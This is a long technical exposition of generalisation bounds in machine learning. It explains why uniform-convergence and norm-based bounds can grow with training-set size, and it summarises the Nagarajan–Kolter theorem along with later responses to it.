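# Why generalisation bounds fail to track growing training sets and new classes

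## What a generalisation bound says and what it assumes

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the difference between a model's average loss on its training data and its expected loss on new data. The limit holds with high probability, and only if the training data and the new data come from the same fixed source. Such bounds belong to statistical learning theory, which studies how well a model trained on some examples will do on others. The theory goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who published their first results in the 1960s, and to Leslie Valiant, who defined "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning in 1984.

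Most practitioners test a trained model on held-back data to see whether it generalises. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* points out that this test gives no reason to expect in advance that a model will generalise. Generalisation bounds are meant to supply that reason, but they cover only training sets enlarged with more of the same kind of data. Engineers usually add new sources and new classes instead.

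### The distribution, the sample and the gap

The data distribution D is a probability distribution over pairs of an input and its correct label, such as a photograph and the name of the animal in it. A training set S contains m such pairs. The standard assumption is that the pairs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from D and none affects which others are drawn.

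A loss function scores each prediction. In classification the score is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. The training loss of a model h, written L_S(h), is its average loss over the m training pairs. Its true loss, L_D(h), is its expected loss on a fresh pair from D. The generalisation gap is L_D(h) − L_S(h). A positive gap means that the training loss understates the true loss.

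Nobody can observe the true loss, but a test set gives an unbiased estimate of it if the set consists of new pairs from D that played no part in training or choosing the model. This estimate is noisier than many people assume. *Generalization in Classification* calculates that estimating an error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 10,000 test examples by the usual large-sample approximation and about 15,000 by a guarantee that holds at any sample size. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns against defining the gap as test error minus training error, as some of the literature does, because that definition hides test-set noise, reuse of the test data, and any shift in the distribution.

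True loss is training loss plus the gap, so the gap alone does not determine whether a model is good. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture has no gap on average, because it learned nothing from the sample, but it is useless. True loss can also fall while the gap rises, or the reverse. Suppose a small network gets 20% of its training images wrong and 22% of new ones, while a larger network gets 0% and 5% wrong. Switching to the larger network cuts the error on new images by 17 points but widens the gap from 2 points to 5.

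As the training set grows, the gap between training and test loss determines the trend of the test loss only under certain conditions. *Generalization error bounds for iterative learning algorithms with bounded updates* (2023) gives two: the training loss is negligible throughout, or it shrinks at least as fast as the gap. Large networks that fit their training data perfectly meet the first condition, which is probably why researchers use the term "generalization error" so loosely. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, use it for a limit on the gap, while Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, use it for the true error rate. Adding the training error to a bound on the gap gives a bound on the true error, but a bound on the true error does not in general give a bound on the gap.

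### The bound for a finite set of models

Take a single model h that somebody chose before looking at the training set. Its losses on the m examples are m independent numbers between 0 and 1, all with the true loss as their mean, so estimating the true loss is like estimating the bias of a coin from m flips. Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, limits the chance of a misleading run:

P( |L_D(h) − L_S(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

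Training breaks the premise. A learning algorithm chooses a model because it does well on S, so the model's losses on S are no longer a fair sample of its losses in general. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, compares this to picking an archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen.

The way round this is to prove the statement for every model that training could possibly return. Let H be a finite set of |H| models, fixed before anyone sees the data. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance that any model in H has a gap of size ε or more is at most 2|H|e^(−2mε²). Set that equal to a small failure probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in H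 satisfies

|L_D(h) − L_S(h)| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

The bound holds for whichever model training picks from H. The theorem is useful because the bound depends on the number of models only through its logarithm, so squaring the number of models only doubles ln|H|. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data.

With δ = 0.05 and m = 60,000, the size of the training set in MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits), the bound for one model fixed in advance is about 0.006. If H contains all the networks that a million 16-bit parameters can describe, it has at most 2^16,000,000 members, so ln|H| is at most about 11.1 million and the bound is about 9.6. Two error rates cannot differ by more than 1, so this bound gives no information. Learning theorists call such a bound vacuous; *Prompts Generalize with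 Low Data* (2025) gives the example of an error limit above 100%. If H instead contains only models that 1,000 bits can describe, ln|H| is about 693 and the bound is about 0.076. A model from that set with 3% training error then has a true error of at most 10.6%, unless the training sample was among the 5% for which the bound can fail.

At this sample size, the bound is vacuous above about 173,000 bits, which is fewer than 11,000 of those 16-bit parameters. Reducing the bound to 1 for the million-parameter networks would take about 5.5 million examples, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 555 million.

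A vacuous bound can still be true. Seldin gives the example of predicting from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd date. There are 2m students, H contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the ID numbers, and the training set is m random draws. Some assignment fits the training set perfectly, but at least half the students never appeared in it, and for them the rule can only guess. The true error is therefore at least 25%. The one-sided version of the bound gives a value of at least 83%, which is correct but loose by a factor of about three. A high value is appropriate for this H, because learning really does fail here.

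A different form of the theorem can give a lower limit when the chosen model makes no training errors. A model with true error ε gets all m examples right with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The same union bound then limits the true error to (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m, with no square root. For the 1,000-bit models, the limit drops from 0.076 to about 0.012. For the million-parameter networks, it is about 185, which is no help because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

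|H| is the number of models that could have been selected using the data in question, not the number of parameters. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let an AI research agent train models on one dataset and compare them on a separate validation set of 5,000 examples. The agent learns only whether each new model beat the best so far. With at most 50 comparisons and at most seven improvements, the validation data can lead to only a limited number of outcomes, however large the networks are. The finite-class bound gives a margin of about 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, where there are about 14 million possible histories. These margins limit the gap between validation loss and true loss, but not the gap between training loss and true loss, for which the number of possible models is far larger.

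### What other bounds put in place of ln|H|

The finite-class theorem is the simplest case of uniform convergence, the property that training loss and true loss are close for every model in a set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter define the uniform convergence bound for H as the smallest ε such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, |L_D(h) − L_S(h)| is at most ε for every h in H. If ε is small, one may pick the model with the lowest training loss and treat that loss as a reliable estimate of its true loss. But ε depends on the model in H with the largest gap between the two losses, even if training would never return that model.

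Real-valued parameters make H infinite, and then ln|H| is of no use. The main families of bounds differ in what they use instead.

VC bounds, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, rely on the fact that even an infinite H can label a finite sample in only finitely many ways. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points on which H can produce every possible labelling. The gap is at most a constant times √((VC + ln(1/δ)) / m). For networks of simple threshold units with p parameters, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives a VC dimension of order p log p, so the bound is vacuous unless there are at least about as many examples as parameters.

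Rademacher bounds use a measure of how well models in H can match random plus and minus signs attached to the examples. This measure depends on the actual inputs, so it can be smaller than the worst case that the VC dimension describes.

Norm-and-margin bounds depend on the trained network. Their complexity term grows with the size of the network's weights and shrinks as its margin increases. The margin is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class.

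PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a probability distribution Q over models rather than a single model. The complexity term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from a distribution P chosen before seeing the data. Training can produce any Q, but the bound grows with this divergence.

Compression bounds use the number of bits needed to write down the trained model in a code fixed beforehand. The 1,000-bit case above is the simplest example. Seldin derives a refinement, called Occam's razor, that gives each model h a weight π(h), with the weights summing to at most 1, and replaces ln|H| with ln(1/π(h)). A model with a short code gets a large weight and so a tighter bound.

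Zhao reads finite-class, VC and PAC-Bayes bounds as increasingly refined measures of how much description it takes to specify what was learned. This reading helps show how a bound's numerator can depend on the number of training examples, m. The VC dimension of a fixed H does not depend on m, but a trained network's weights, margin and compressed length, and the distance of Q from P, are all products of training and may change with the training set. A bound with √m in the denominator need not fall as m grows if its numerator grows too.

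### First the distribution, then the sample

Valle-Pérez and Louis state the general form of these theorems: for every distribution D, with probability at least 1 − δ over a sample S of m examples from D, the gap is at most a complexity term divided by a power of m. Because "for every distribution D" comes first, D can be any distribution but must stay fixed, and both the training set and the true loss refer to it.

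Increasing m in the theorem therefore means taking a larger sample from the same D. Suppose a team has 60,000 photographs from one website and adds 180,000 from three others. The sample is four times as large, so for a fixed finite H the formula gives half the old value. But the true loss in the new bound is the expected loss on D′, the mixture of all four sites, and the theorem applies only if the pooled photographs are an i.i.d. sample from that mixture. The old and new bounds may both be correct, but neither limits the loss on D′ of a model trained on D. Nor does any theorem of this form imply that the measured gap should halve, because the two gaps are for different distributions. If the new photographs also include new kinds of animal, the set of possible labels changes along with D. The bound for D doesn't cover a class that never occurs under D, however large m is.

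A correct bound that holds for every D can give the wrong rate for each individual D, even when the distribution never changes. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that such a bound allows the worst distribution to be a different one at each sample size. A learning curve, which plots test error against m, belongs to a single D. The bound therefore follows the upper envelope of all the curves, which can have a different shape from every one of them. Their simplest example is a finite H in which some model makes no errors. If ε is the smallest non-zero true error of any model in H, the probability that some model with non-zero true error makes no mistakes on m examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, so the expected error falls exponentially for any given D. The best bound that holds for all such distributions at once falls only as 1/m.

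### What data can test

No experiment can refute a correctly proved bound if the data meet its assumptions. A single violation proves little, because at δ = 0.05 the gap may exceed the bound on up to one training set in twenty. If 200 of 1,000 independently drawn training sets violated the bound, we would conclude that an assumption had failed or that there was a mistake in the proof or the arithmetic.

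Whether the assumptions hold is an empirical question. Seldin distinguishes two ways the i.i.d. assumption can fail. First, the training examples may depend on one another, so the training loss may approach the true loss more slowly than the theorem states, or never. Second, the new data may come from a different distribution, as when a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* is applied to Twitter. Deployment itself can cause such a change, for example when a system predicts congestion on a network link and operators reroute traffic in response. A separate and easily overlooked condition is that H, P or the code must be fixed without reference to the sample. The theorem does not apply if a researcher looks at the trained network and then devises a code that gives it a short description.

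Experiments can also show whether a bound is small enough to be informative. This requires only one trained model and some arithmetic. The result depends heavily on the number of training examples, m. For prompts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the finite-class bound is about 0.1 with 60,000 examples and about 2.3 with 100 examples.

The remaining test is whether a bound tracks the gap, that is, rises and falls with it at a similar rate when conditions change. A bound's size doesn't settle this, since a bound a hundred times too large could still have the right shape and a small one could stay flat while the gap moved. Valle-Pérez and Louis list both tightness and tracking among seven properties they want from a theory of generalisation, and ask for the right trend across datasets, training-set sizes, architectures and optimisers. Nagarajan and Kolter say that, at a minimum, a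 bound should decrease with the training-set size m at the same rate as the gap does. The VC bound does decrease with m, but at the same rate for every dataset, whereas measured rates differ between datasets. Some later bounds that were designed to be tighter increase with m.

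## Bounds that rise as the training set grows

In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter reported that several well-known bounds for deep networks rose as the training set size m grew, although the test error fell. The data distribution D stayed the same. The bounds all had √m in the denominator, so their numerators must have grown faster than √m.

### The norm-and-margin bound

Take a network with d layers of w units each. Training starts from random weight matrices Z_1, …, Z_d and ends at W_1, …, W_d, and no input vector is longer than B. For a chosen margin γ, the theorem limits the true error rate to the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ, plus a complexity term. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that term is

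B · d · √w · (‖W_1‖ × … × ‖W_d‖) · dist / (γ√m)

Here ‖W_i‖ is the spectral norm of layer i, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The product of the spectral norms limits how much the whole network can amplify a small change in its input. The other factor, dist, measures how far training moved the weights from their starting point:

dist = √( Σ ‖W_i − Z_i‖_F² / ‖W_i‖² )

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues published this form of the bound in 2018. Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky published a closely related bound in 2017 that measures the distance differently.

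The margin is in the denominator because the wider the margin by which a network favours the right class, the larger the change needed to alter its answer. Dividing by the margin also corrects for scale, since doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the spectral product and every margin.

Such bounds looked promising because they replace much of the parameter count with norms. Depth and width still appear in the formula, but if the norms stay small and training moves the weights only a little, the complexity term could in principle be much smaller than one based on counting parameters. Depth is still a problem because the norms multiply across layers. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) shows this for an older bound based on the product of Frobenius norms. Even if every layer has a spectral norm of 1, the bound requires on the order of r^L examples for L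 layers of rank r with equal singular values, or about 100,000 for five layers of rank 10.

### The MNIST experiment

Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST training sets of different sizes. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a batch size of 1, updating the weights after each example. They stopped training each network once 99% of its training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that all the networks reached the same standard. The training error was then at most 1%, so the test error exceeded the gap between test and training error by no more than one percentage point.

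As the training set size m grew, the test error fell as m^−0.43, but the bounds rose as m^0.68. The distance from initialisation (without the division by spectral norms) grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m.

A rough sum of the exponents comes close to that last figure. The spectral product contributes 1 and the distance contributes 0.4. The formula also divides each layer's distance by its spectral norm, which subtracts about 0.2, because five norms whose product grows as m must grow as m^0.2 on average. Dividing by √m subtracts another 0.5, which leaves 0.7.

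With 16 times as much data, the test error falls about 3.3-fold and the bound rises about 6.6-fold, so the ratio of bound to error grows about 22-fold. The bound holds at both sizes, but anyone who used it to predict the effect of more data would wrongly expect the test error to rise.

The older parameter-count bound does better on this point. It is of order d·w/√m, and its numerator depends only on the architecture, so it falls fourfold when the data grow 16-fold, close to the measured 3.3. But the bound is too large. With d = 5 and w = 1,024, it is about 21 for all 60,000 MNIST training images, ignoring constants and logarithms, and it would need about 26 million examples to reach 1. The numerator is large because the bound must hold for every network of that architecture, including those that memorise random labels. Norm-based bounds were meant to replace this numerator with a smaller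 quantity, but that quantity turned out to depend on m.

### Why the norms grow

Each additional training example can change the weights in a way that has almost no effect on predictions for new data. Nagarajan and Kolter showed this with a linear classifier. One block of input coordinates identifies the class, and a second, very large block contains only random noise. The weights start at zero, and gradient descent adds each training input to them, with a plus or minus sign according to its label. The noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the sum of m of them has a length proportional to √m. The noise in a new input is also nearly orthogonal to this sum, so the classifier still labels the input correctly. But the weights' distance from initialisation has grown enough to cancel a √m in the denominator of a bound that depends on that distance. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues had earlier traced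 a similar growth in kernel methods to wrong labels, but in this example every label is correct.

The MNIST networks showed signs of the same effect. When two networks started from the same weights but were trained on different random samples, the distance between them grew with m at about the same rate as the distance from initialisation. The distance also grew with m when two networks were trained on the same sample in a different order. Yet every network on the straight line between two such solutions had the same test error as the solutions. Much of the movement therefore depended on the choice and order of training examples and did not affect accuracy. Measuring distance from the centre of the region that SGD reaches, instead of from the starting point, would not fix the bounds, because that region also gets wider as m grows.

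*Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) gives a more exact theory for a simpler model, linear regression with more coefficients than examples. Many sets of coefficients then fit the data perfectly, and the theory describes the set with the smallest ℓ_p norm, (Σ|w_j|^p)^(1/p), where p is above 1 and at most 2. It predicts how the ℓ_r norms of that solution, with r between 1 and p, change with the sample size m. In the paper's simulations, the norms at first grew roughly as √m. Beyond a certain sample size, the theory predicts that norms with r above 2(p − 1) level off, while the others grow as m to the power 1/r − 1/(2(p − 1)). With p = 1.75, for example, the ℓ_1.6 norm levels off while the ℓ_1 norm grows as the cube root of m.

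In a simulation with 50,000 coefficients, only one of them truly non-zero, and p = 1.5, the change occurred near 1,400 examples, as the theory predicted. With p = 1.9 it did not occur, and the norms were still growing at the largest sample size. A bound can therefore appear to work or fail on the same fitted model, depending on which norm it contains. Zhang and Louis found the same pattern in diagonal linear networks, a very simple kind of network, trained by gradient descent. It is less certain that the pattern carries over to deep networks. *Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of generalisation measures, reports only that some failures of norm-based bounds in deep learning appear to follow the prediction.

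### Other batch sizes, losses and margins

The size of the effect depends heavily on how the network is built and trained. The rates below are all from Nagarajan and Kolter, and the 16-fold figures are calculated from them.

| Setting | Bounds | Test error | Effect of 16 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size 1, depth 5, width 1,024 | m^0.68 | m^−0.43 | bounds up 6.6-fold, error down 3.3-fold |
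| The same, with the median margin as γ | m^0.48 | m^−0.43 | bounds up 3.8-fold, error down 3.3-fold |
| Batch size 32 | m^−0.23 | m^−0.44 | bounds down 1.9-fold, error down 3.4-fold |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | m^−0.066 at best | m^−0.35 | bounds down 1.2-fold, error down 2.6-fold |

With batches of 32, the bounds fall as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that larger batches make the updates less noisy, which reduces irrelevant movement in the weights. Batch size also changes the number of updates in each pass through the data, so this comparison alone can't show that noise is the cause. The better trend also doesn't mean that the bounds reflect generalisation better. At a fixed 16,384 examples, increasing the batch size lowered the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, while the test error rose slightly.

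These experiments used cross-entropy loss. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights always reduce this loss further, so the norms might depend mainly on when training stops. Squared loss, by contrast, has a minimum at a finite distance, but the norms still grew with it, though more slowly. The distance grew as m^0.35 and the spectral product as about m^0.32, while the test loss fell as m^−0.38. By the same rough count as before, a bound with a fixed margin would stay about flat or rise slightly.

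A larger γ shrinks the complexity term but makes more training examples count as errors. Setting γ to the median training margin puts the first term at one half, which is no better than guessing between two classes. Even then the bounds rose, because the median margin grew only as about m^0.2. Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, published a smaller demonstration that anyone can rerun. In it, a two-layer network learns to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.2. As the training set grows from 256 to 16,384 examples, the test error falls and three bounds rise. With γ set to the median margin, the bounds rise more slowly and may level off towards the end.

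Training margins might also overstate the margins on new data, regardless of norms, if a network had a simple decision boundary but unusually high outputs right at its training points. Nagarajan and Kolter call this pseudo-overfitting. On MNIST, the difference between average training and test margins shrank with training set size m as m^−0.33, so pseudo-overfitting cannot explain why the bounds rise.

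### Two bounds that fell

Nagarajan and Kolter then used a theorem to argue that uniform convergence itself was the problem. Other researchers looked for bounds without the terms that caused the rise.

An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound covers a network with randomly perturbed weights. Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*, extended it to the trained network itself, using the fact that small random changes to the weights rarely alter an answer that has a large margin. Up to constants, their complexity term is

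( effective curvature + ‖θ − θ_0‖² / σ² ) / 2m

Here θ is the vector of trained weights. The reference point θ_0 and the variance σ² are fixed before training. The effective curvature is a sum over the weights for which the training loss curves sharply. This bound has no spectral product, and its denominator contains m instead of √m. If the distance grows as m^0.4, its square grows as m^0.8, so the squared-distance term in the bound falls as m^−0.2.

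Banerjee and colleagues trained networks on 100 to 10,000 examples from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The bound fell with the test error in networks of four and eight layers, and with batch sizes of 16 and 128. The spectral product still grew in their networks, which supports the 2019 measurement, but the fall in the bound shows that a bound need not depend on that product.

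However, the plots from Banerjee and colleagues don't show how the complete bound changes with m. The formula they give for the plotted bound omits an exponential term and an extra margin that the theorem requires on the training examples. Both depend on the size of the trained weights, which grew with m. The theorem also multiplies the training loss by about 2.6 at the setting they used, which matters unless that loss is close to zero.

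Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization*, modelled the path of the weights during SGD as a fractal curve and used its fractal dimension in place of the number of parameters. For a small network on CIFAR-10, the estimated dimension fell slightly, from 3.1 to 2.7, as the training set grew from 1,000 to 4,000 images per class. They also trained two larger networks, ResNet-56 and WideResNet-28-10, on 5,000 to 50,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 10,000 to 50,000 from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The computed bound fell with the gap in test loss, and on the full CIFAR-10 training set it came close to the gap.

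Tan and colleagues computed an estimate of their bound, which is not a guarantee. The theorem refers to every set of weights that SGD could reach from any sample, but the estimate uses a single training run and drops an unknown constant. The theorem also assumes a loss between 0 and 1, but cross-entropy has no upper limit.

The downward trend also has a fairly mechanical explanation. Apart from the dimension, the main quantity in the numerator is the square root of the sum, over all training examples, of the squared change in loss between the start and end of training. If the loss drops by a similar amount on each example, this quantity grows as √m, and dividing by m leaves 1/√m. The bound would fall in the same way for a network that memorised random labels, unless the network's estimated dimension rose enough to offset the fall. Yet that network's generalisation gap would stay large however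 many such examples it saw.

### Norm-based bounds since then

Norm-based bounds have become much smaller since 2019, at least for shallow networks. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) proves a bound for networks with one hidden layer. It uses a path norm, which multiplies the distance each hidden unit's incoming weights moved during training by the size of its outgoing weights, then sums over all hidden units. Apart from a factor for the number of classes, this norm is never larger than the product of Frobenius norms in earlier bounds of this type, and it can be far smaller. In tests on distinguishing 1s from 7s in MNIST and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, the bound stayed below 1 for networks with far more parameters than examples.

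These tests varied the width, from 64 to 262,144 hidden units on MNIST, and kept the number of examples fixed at 13,007 for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10. They are good evidence about width, where the old bounds were also poor, but they don't show whether the bound rises as the training set grows, which was the 2019 problem. For inputs of length 1, the main term of Lei and Xie's bound is the path norm divided by √m, where m is the number of examples, so it falls with more data only if the path norm grows more slowly than √m. The path norm depends on how the network was trained, and *Position* warns that small changes to training that barely affect accuracy can drastically change many measures of this kind.

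## What was proved about the limits of uniform convergence

The norm-based bounds that rise on MNIST all rely on uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed learning problems in which no choice of norm can fix such bounds. In these problems, a classifier makes almost no errors on new data, yet every two-sided uniform convergence bound is close to 1, even with exact knowledge of the data distribution and the training algorithm.

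### The smallest set of models a bound can cover

A uniform convergence bound gets tighter if its set of models, H, leaves out those that training never returns. Nagarajan and Kolter took this pruning as far as it can go. Let T be a collection of training sets of size m that contains a random sample from D with probability at least 1 − δ. Let H_T contain only the models that the algorithm returns on the training sets in T. The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound is the smallest ε, over all possible choices of T, such that

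|L_D(h) − L_S(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H_T and every S in T

Any smaller H_T would lack some of the models the algorithm returns, and the guarantee would no longer hold with probability 1 − δ.

The definition compares each model with every training set in T, not only the one it was trained on. Suppose each model has a different bad training set, on which it does terribly. We can leave a fraction δ of all training sets out of T, but we must leave out the same ones for every model, so T still contains the bad training sets of most models.

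The paper illustrates the problem with an artificial learner. The inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, and the learner labels every input correctly except the mirror images (−x) of its own training inputs. A new input will almost certainly not be one of those mirror images, so the true error is zero, and so is the training error. But the mirrored training set is exactly as likely a sample as the original, and the model mislabels every input in it. The tightest uniform convergence bound is therefore 1.

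### A linear classifier that memorises noise

The main example is the linear classifier mentioned earlier, whose noise weights grow as √m. The first block of each input, which identifies the class, is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The second block consists of N coordinates of Gaussian noise, each with variance 32/N, so its squared length is close to 32. Training adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label, so after m examples the weights are

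w_1 = 2mu and w_2 = y_1 z_1 + … + y_m z_m

where z_i is the noise in the i-th example. The classifier computes a score, w_1 · (first block) + w_2 · (second block), and predicts the score's sign. The score times the true label is positive exactly when the prediction is right.

In an example with m = 100 and N = 100,000, the first block contributes 2mu · 2yu. Multiplying this by the label gives 4m‖u‖² = 4 for every point. The remaining contribution depends on whether w_2 includes the point's own noise.

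| Point | Class block | Its own noise | Noise from other points | Score times label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training point | 4 | +32 | 0 ± 1 | about 36 |
| New point | 4 | none | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| Training point with its noise negated | 4 | −32 | 0 ± 1 | about −28 |

The other examples contribute only a random amount with a standard deviation of √(m · 32 · 32/N), or about 1. The classifier gets every training point right. It gets a new point wrong only if the random amount falls below −4, so the true error ε is about 0.00004.

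Reversing the sign of every noise vector in the training set S, while leaving the class blocks and labels unchanged, gives a second data set S′. Gaussian noise is symmetric about zero, so S′ has the same probability density as S. The classifier trained on S gives every point in S′ a score of about −28 and gets them all wrong.

This is enough to make the bound fail. Whatever T someone chooses, a random S lies outside it with probability at most δ. Because S′ has the same distribution as S, it also lies outside T with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, about 90% of samples or more have both S and S′ in T, and almost all of those samples give a classifier with a tiny true error that misclassifies all of S′. One such sample is sufficient. Its classifier, h, belongs to H_T and S′ belongs to T, so the bound must be at least

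|L_D(h) − L_S′(h)| = |ε − 1| = 1 − ε

or about 0.9999 in this case. Nagarajan and Kolter proved the general result for any δ below 1/4, provided that N exceeds m by a large enough factor. Their proof uses generous constants and would ask for roughly 900,000 noise coordinates when m = 100, but the direct arithmetic above shows that 100,000 are plenty.

An ordinary norm-based bound also fails here. The weights have a length of about 60 and the inputs about 5.7, so dividing the product of these lengths by the margin of 36 and by √100 gives about 0.9, before constants. The theorem goes further by showing that no cleverer description of the weights would give a useful bound. Even if we fix w_1 at its learned value and discard any fraction δ of the possible noise vectors, the remaining models give a bound near 1.

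The result also covers bounds that give a separate value for each model. The result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests for PAC-Bayes bounds converted to apply to a single network. Nagarajan and Kolter call these bounds nearly vacuous too, but for one standard conversion method, their proof gives a lower limit of only about 0.22 as ε approaches zero. A bound of 0.22 would be far above the true error but still informative.

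In the example, each sample size has its own learning problem, because the length of u is 1/√m and N must grow with m. If we instead fix the length of u at 0.1 and N at 100,000, the class block contributes 0.04m to a point's score, while the point's own noise still contributes 32. At m = 1,000, a negated point then scores about 40 − 32 = 8, give or take 3, and the classifier gets more than 99% of S′ right, so the argument from S′ no longer gives a large bound. The theorem therefore proves that uniform convergence can fail at any given m, but not that the tightest bound stays high as the sample from one distribution grows.

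### The same effect in a trained network

A second experiment did keep the distribution fixed. Nagarajan and Kolter drew inputs uniformly from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units to tell which sphere each input was on. They used SGD with a batch size of 64 on training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, and trained until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10.

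The test error fell roughly as m^−0.5, so 16 times as much data cut it about fourfold. To make the bad data set, the researchers moved each training point straight inwards or outwards to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. Uniformly spread points stay uniformly spread under this move, so the new set is again as likely as the original. The network misclassified every point in this set, even with 65,000 training points, although it had not been trained to do so. Plots of the decision boundary showed it bending around each training point, far enough to put the nearest point on the other sphere on the wrong side.

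Here the evidence that uniform convergence fails comes from measured errors, not from a formula for the trained weights. The experiment shows that the failure can persist while m grows 16-fold and exceeds the number of input dimensions, but this depends on the details of the task. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both the test data and the bad set perfectly, so the lower limit on the bound disappeared. The network also no longer misclassifies all of the bad set if m becomes too large for the network's width and the input dimension, so the experiment doesn't show that the failure persists however much data one adds.

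Nagarajan and Kolter also proved a version for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations, in which only the output layer is trained. This version requires far fewer noise dimensions than the one for the linear classifier, since their number only has to grow with the logarithm of m.

### How far the result reaches

All three examples use distributions that Nagarajan and Kolter designed, and training without explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. They say that uniform convergence may still work with such a penalty. The theorem is therefore far from covering networks in general use. For those, they conjecture that SGD finds a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny fluctuations where new data rarely fall. The simple part would explain the low test error, and the fluctuations would ruin the bound. They also suspect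 that earlier researchers obtained small bounds for compressed or randomised networks because compression and randomisation smooth the fluctuations away. In the MNIST measurements, much of the weights' movement had no effect on accuracy, which is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't prove it.

The theorem is consistent with Vapnik and Chervonenkis's proof that a set of binary classifiers is learnable if and only if uniform convergence holds for it (an equivalence that fails when the number of labels is unlimited). Learnability requires low excess error on every distribution, so an algorithm can do well on one easy distribution even if the models it returns there form a set that is not learnable.

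A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the absolute difference between training loss and true loss. On S′ the classifier has a high training loss and a low true loss. A model is unsafe in the opposite case, when its training loss is low and its true loss is high. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, point out that the argument does not apply to a one-sided bound, which limits only L_D(h) − L_S(h). If an algorithm nearly always returns models with a true error of at most ε, we can choose T so that every model in H_T has such an error. Training loss is never negative, so the one-sided difference can't exceed ε on any data set.

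This objection is correct, but it doesn't yet explain the low error, because we know the one-sided bound is small only from already knowing that the true error is small. A useful proof would have to establish the one-sided bound first and then deduce the low error from it. Zhou and colleagues say that nobody can rule out such a proof mathematically. They also agree with Nagarajan and Kolter that existing proofs essentially control both directions, so the 2019 theorem applies to the techniques people were using.

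### Two ways to keep uniform convergence

Zhou and colleagues studied linear regression with noisy labels, where each input has a few useful features and a huge number of junk features. With so many features, many sets of weights fit the training labels exactly, noise included. The set with the smallest norm has an expected squared error on new data that approaches σ², the variance of the label noise and the lowest error any predictor can achieve. Since these weights have zero training loss, a bound would have to approach σ² to explain their success.

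Two-sided uniform convergence gives at least 3σ². This is easiest to see when there are no useful features and the labels are pure noise. A model trained on a copy of the data with every input negated predicts −y on an original input with label y. Its squared error there is (2y)², which averages 4σ², while its true loss is σ², so the gap is 3σ². If the set contains all models whose norm is at most that of the minimum-norm solution, the largest gap grows without limit.

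They then considered only models that fit the training set perfectly. This excludes a model trained on the negated data, which has a large loss on the original data. In the limit, the worst true loss among perfect-fitting models with a norm of at most α times the minimum is α²σ², so a norm 10% above the minimum raises the true loss by at most 21%. This guarantee requires both a small norm and a perfect fit.

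Valiant used this weaker kind of uniform convergence in 1984, and the finite-class limit for models with no training errors is an example of it. An earlier general bound of this type is too loose to explain the regression result, because it includes a factor of 200,000 log³ m and the explanation requires a factor of exactly 1. Zhou and colleagues obtained that factor for Gaussian data when the number of junk features goes to infinity before the sample size does. They suspect that something similar holds more widely.

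Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, kept the two-sided version but applied it to a different model. For a trained model h, choose a surrogate q that behaves similarly and comes from a simpler set. The gap of h then splits, on average, into three parts:

L_D(h) − L_S(h) = [L_D(h) − L_D(q)] + [L_D(q) − L_S(q)] + [L_S(q) − L_S(h)]

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle part, the surrogate's own gap. The other parts measure how much the two models differ in true loss and in training loss, and need separate arguments.

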